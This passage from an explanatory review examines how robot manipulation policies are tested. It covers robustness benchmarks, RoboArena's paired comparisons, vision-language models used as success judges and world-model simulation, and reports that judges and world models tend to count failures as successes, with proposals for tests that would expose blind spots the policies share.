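Fei and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%, which is good evidence that many of the earlier failures came from a lack of varied camera angles in training. But the same software produced the changes in both the training data and the test, so the policy might do worse with other kinds of camera change. With a changed starting pose, its success rate rose only from 22% to 30%.

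Newer policies do much better overall. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the policy ABot-M0 succeeded in 80% of the benchmark's 10,030 variants without training on them. The world action model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8%, about two points ahead of π0.5. The table compares success rates for six of the seven changes.

| What changed | Average of the ten 2025 models | OpenVLA-OFT with varied data | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
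|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 26% | 93% | 66% | 61% |
| Starting pose | 27% | 30% | 61% | 96% |
| Layout | 59% | 78% | Not reported | 58% |
| Instruction | 63% | 86% | 84% | 91% |
| Lighting | 67% | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| Background | 72% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

ΔWAM handles changes in starting pose well, so not every policy has that weakness anymore. Camera changes remain difficult. Another 2026 policy, from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, succeeded only 9.8% of the time when the camera moved.

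*LIBERO-PRO* tests three well-known models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, more harshly than the standard benchmark does. All three had scored above 90% on that benchmark, but their success rates fell to near zero in most tests with moved objects or altered tasks. One exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects.

The mistakes look like memorisation. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the robot reached for the empty spot. The standard test did not reveal this shared weakness because the bottle was always roughly where it had been in training.

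### Letting evaluators choose the tasks

RoboArena lets evaluators choose their own tasks instead of using a fixed list. When an evaluator at one of the seven universities requests a test, a central server picks two policies at random without revealing which they are. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from nearly the same starting conditions. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress, chooses the better one and explains the choice.

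To check the method, Atreya and colleagues compared the ranking from the 612 pairs with a fuller one based on all 4,284 attempts. The paired comparisons matched the fuller ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

This freedom helps evaluators find blind spots. Developers can't tune a policy to tasks that nobody has chosen yet, and an evaluator who notices a robot struggling with clutter can try a more crowded shelf. But evaluators rarely change one thing at a time, so it is harder to tell whether the clutter, the lighting or the object caused a failure.

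All seven sites also use the DROID rig, and every policy was trained on DROID. This shared setup makes the comparison between policies fair, but the test can't show which failures would disappear with a different robot or training set. Many of RoboArena's developers also helped build DROID, and they may choose the same sorts of rooms and tasks.

Evaluators who want to compare policies also have little reason to keep choosing tasks that every policy fails, because those failures do little to show which policy is better. But they may be the most useful results for finding shared blind spots.

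### AI judges

Watching thousands of attempts is slow, so researchers increasingly use a vision-language model to judge whether the robot succeeded. Guru and colleagues tested such models on the harder task of labeling each attempt as a success or one of four kinds of failure. The best model was right about 52% of the time, compared with 20% for random labels. Some models often reported that the gripper had tried to grasp an object when it hadn't touched anything.

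*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The judges had to decide only whether each attempt had succeeded. The best scored 0.77 on balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, where guessing scores 0.5. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on precise contact. When the evidence was unclear, judges tended to report success, so an attempt that left a plug just short of its socket could easily be judged a success.

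Navasardyan and colleagues report that the judges mostly made different mistakes. For each pair of judges, they divided the number of attempts both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong, and the average was 0.28.

But 0.28 isn't necessarily low. The two best judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, were each wrong about a quarter of the time. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.14, but it was 0.27, so they shared about 1.7 times as many errors as expected by chance. A majority vote of the top three judges scored 0.78, barely better than the best one alone, and only 0.55 on the assembly tasks.

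Not every judge is biased towards success. In a test of 100 real clips, *OSCAR* (2026) found that GPT-5 rejected 90% of the failures but missed about a third of the successes. Testers therefore need to check a judge on their own tasks before trusting it.

Training a specialised judge can help with familiar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained one that reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on the SO-101 arm. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the judge scored a success above a failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the same model before the training. A judge can therefore have gaps in its own training data, and if the policy has the same gaps, the test may miss the failures they cause.

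Judging errors also affect which policies developers keep. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) used judges to decide whether to accept each update to a self-improving policy. Decisions by general vision-language models and an existing robot reward model matched the simulator's success check in 24 to 27 of 38 cases, while those by a classifier built for the purpose matched in 35. Two firms using the same weak judge could each keep an update that made their robots worse on the same shelves.

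### Testing inside a world model

A world model can also replace the simulator. The policy outputs a movement, the world model predicts the next images, and the policy responds to them. An AI judge or a person then decides from the finished video whether the robot succeeded. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that this preserved the ranking of policies, although realistic contact with objects remained difficult.

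*RoboWorld* (2026) recreated RoboArena's tests for eight policies in 100 GPU-hours, and its scores correlated with the real leaderboard at r = 0.989. The world model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reached 0.983 for six policies. Correlations this high are strong evidence that the models rank policies well, but as with simulators, they don't rule out a weakness that every policy shares.

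World models also tend to flatter weak policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models often turned failed grasps into completed tasks. On average, the success rate in their videos was

0.919 × true success rate + 0.087

A policy that really succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that succeeded 90% of the time would appear to succeed about 91% of the time. The error is therefore largest where policies usually fail, which makes a shared blind spot look less serious than it is. The new model in *DreamTrue* removed most of this bias and cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

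Realistic images don't guarantee a good test. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven video world models using 324,000 short generated segments. It found that staying faithful to the robot's actions over a long task mattered more than making each frame look real. Video generation settings can matter too. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some world models ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order, when they generated video in only two steps.

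A test's starting scenes can also hide shared blind spots. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores correlated strongly with real ones, but every test started from a scene drawn from the simulator's training distribution. If neither the policy nor the world model has seen a crowded shelf, such a test will never include one. A firm that trains a robot on video from Cosmos and then tests it in Cosmos also risks having the same physical error in both, so the robot could pass by learning the error.

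### Tests that could expose a shared gap

The most direct remedy is to draw test conditions from the places where robots will work. RoboArena comes closest to this, but its evaluators choose the scenes. Testers could pick homes at random, record what people there want done, and test every robot on those requests. If 5% of homes have a certain feature, a random sample of 59 homes has a 95% chance of including at least one with it. Testers would then need more homes with that feature to measure how often the robots fail in them.

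The sample shouldn't come only from existing customers. Firms sell robots to people whose homes suit the robots, and owners soon stop asking for jobs the robot can't do. A log of customers' requests could therefore include few that involve crowded shelves because the robots are bad at them.

Testers could also hold back a physics engine that developers haven't used for training or choosing their final model. This should catch policies that depend on one engine's contact errors. The engines need to differ, since Newton can run a version of MuJoCo and would then share many of its errors. Li and colleagues got similar results in SAPIEN and Isaac Sim, so a second engine may add little for simple tasks with rigid objects. Testing in a second engine also can't reveal effects that both engines leave out, so some tests still need real objects.

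Finally, developers could publish the result of every attempt. On LIBERO-Plus, ABot-M0 fails 34% of the camera tests and ΔWAM fails 39%. If both ran the same tests, the share that both failed could be anywhere from 0% to 34%, and would be about 13% if their failures were independent. The published averages aren't enough to calculate the actual share, but results for each variant would be, without new experiments.

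A useful record would identify the policy, scene, instruction and starting conditions, and include the outcome and preferably a video. Chen has published 20,628 individual predictions by robot judges, so releasing results in this much detail is practical. Developers should also run each case more than once where they can. ABot-M0's results come from one attempt per variant, so some of its failures may be bad luck.
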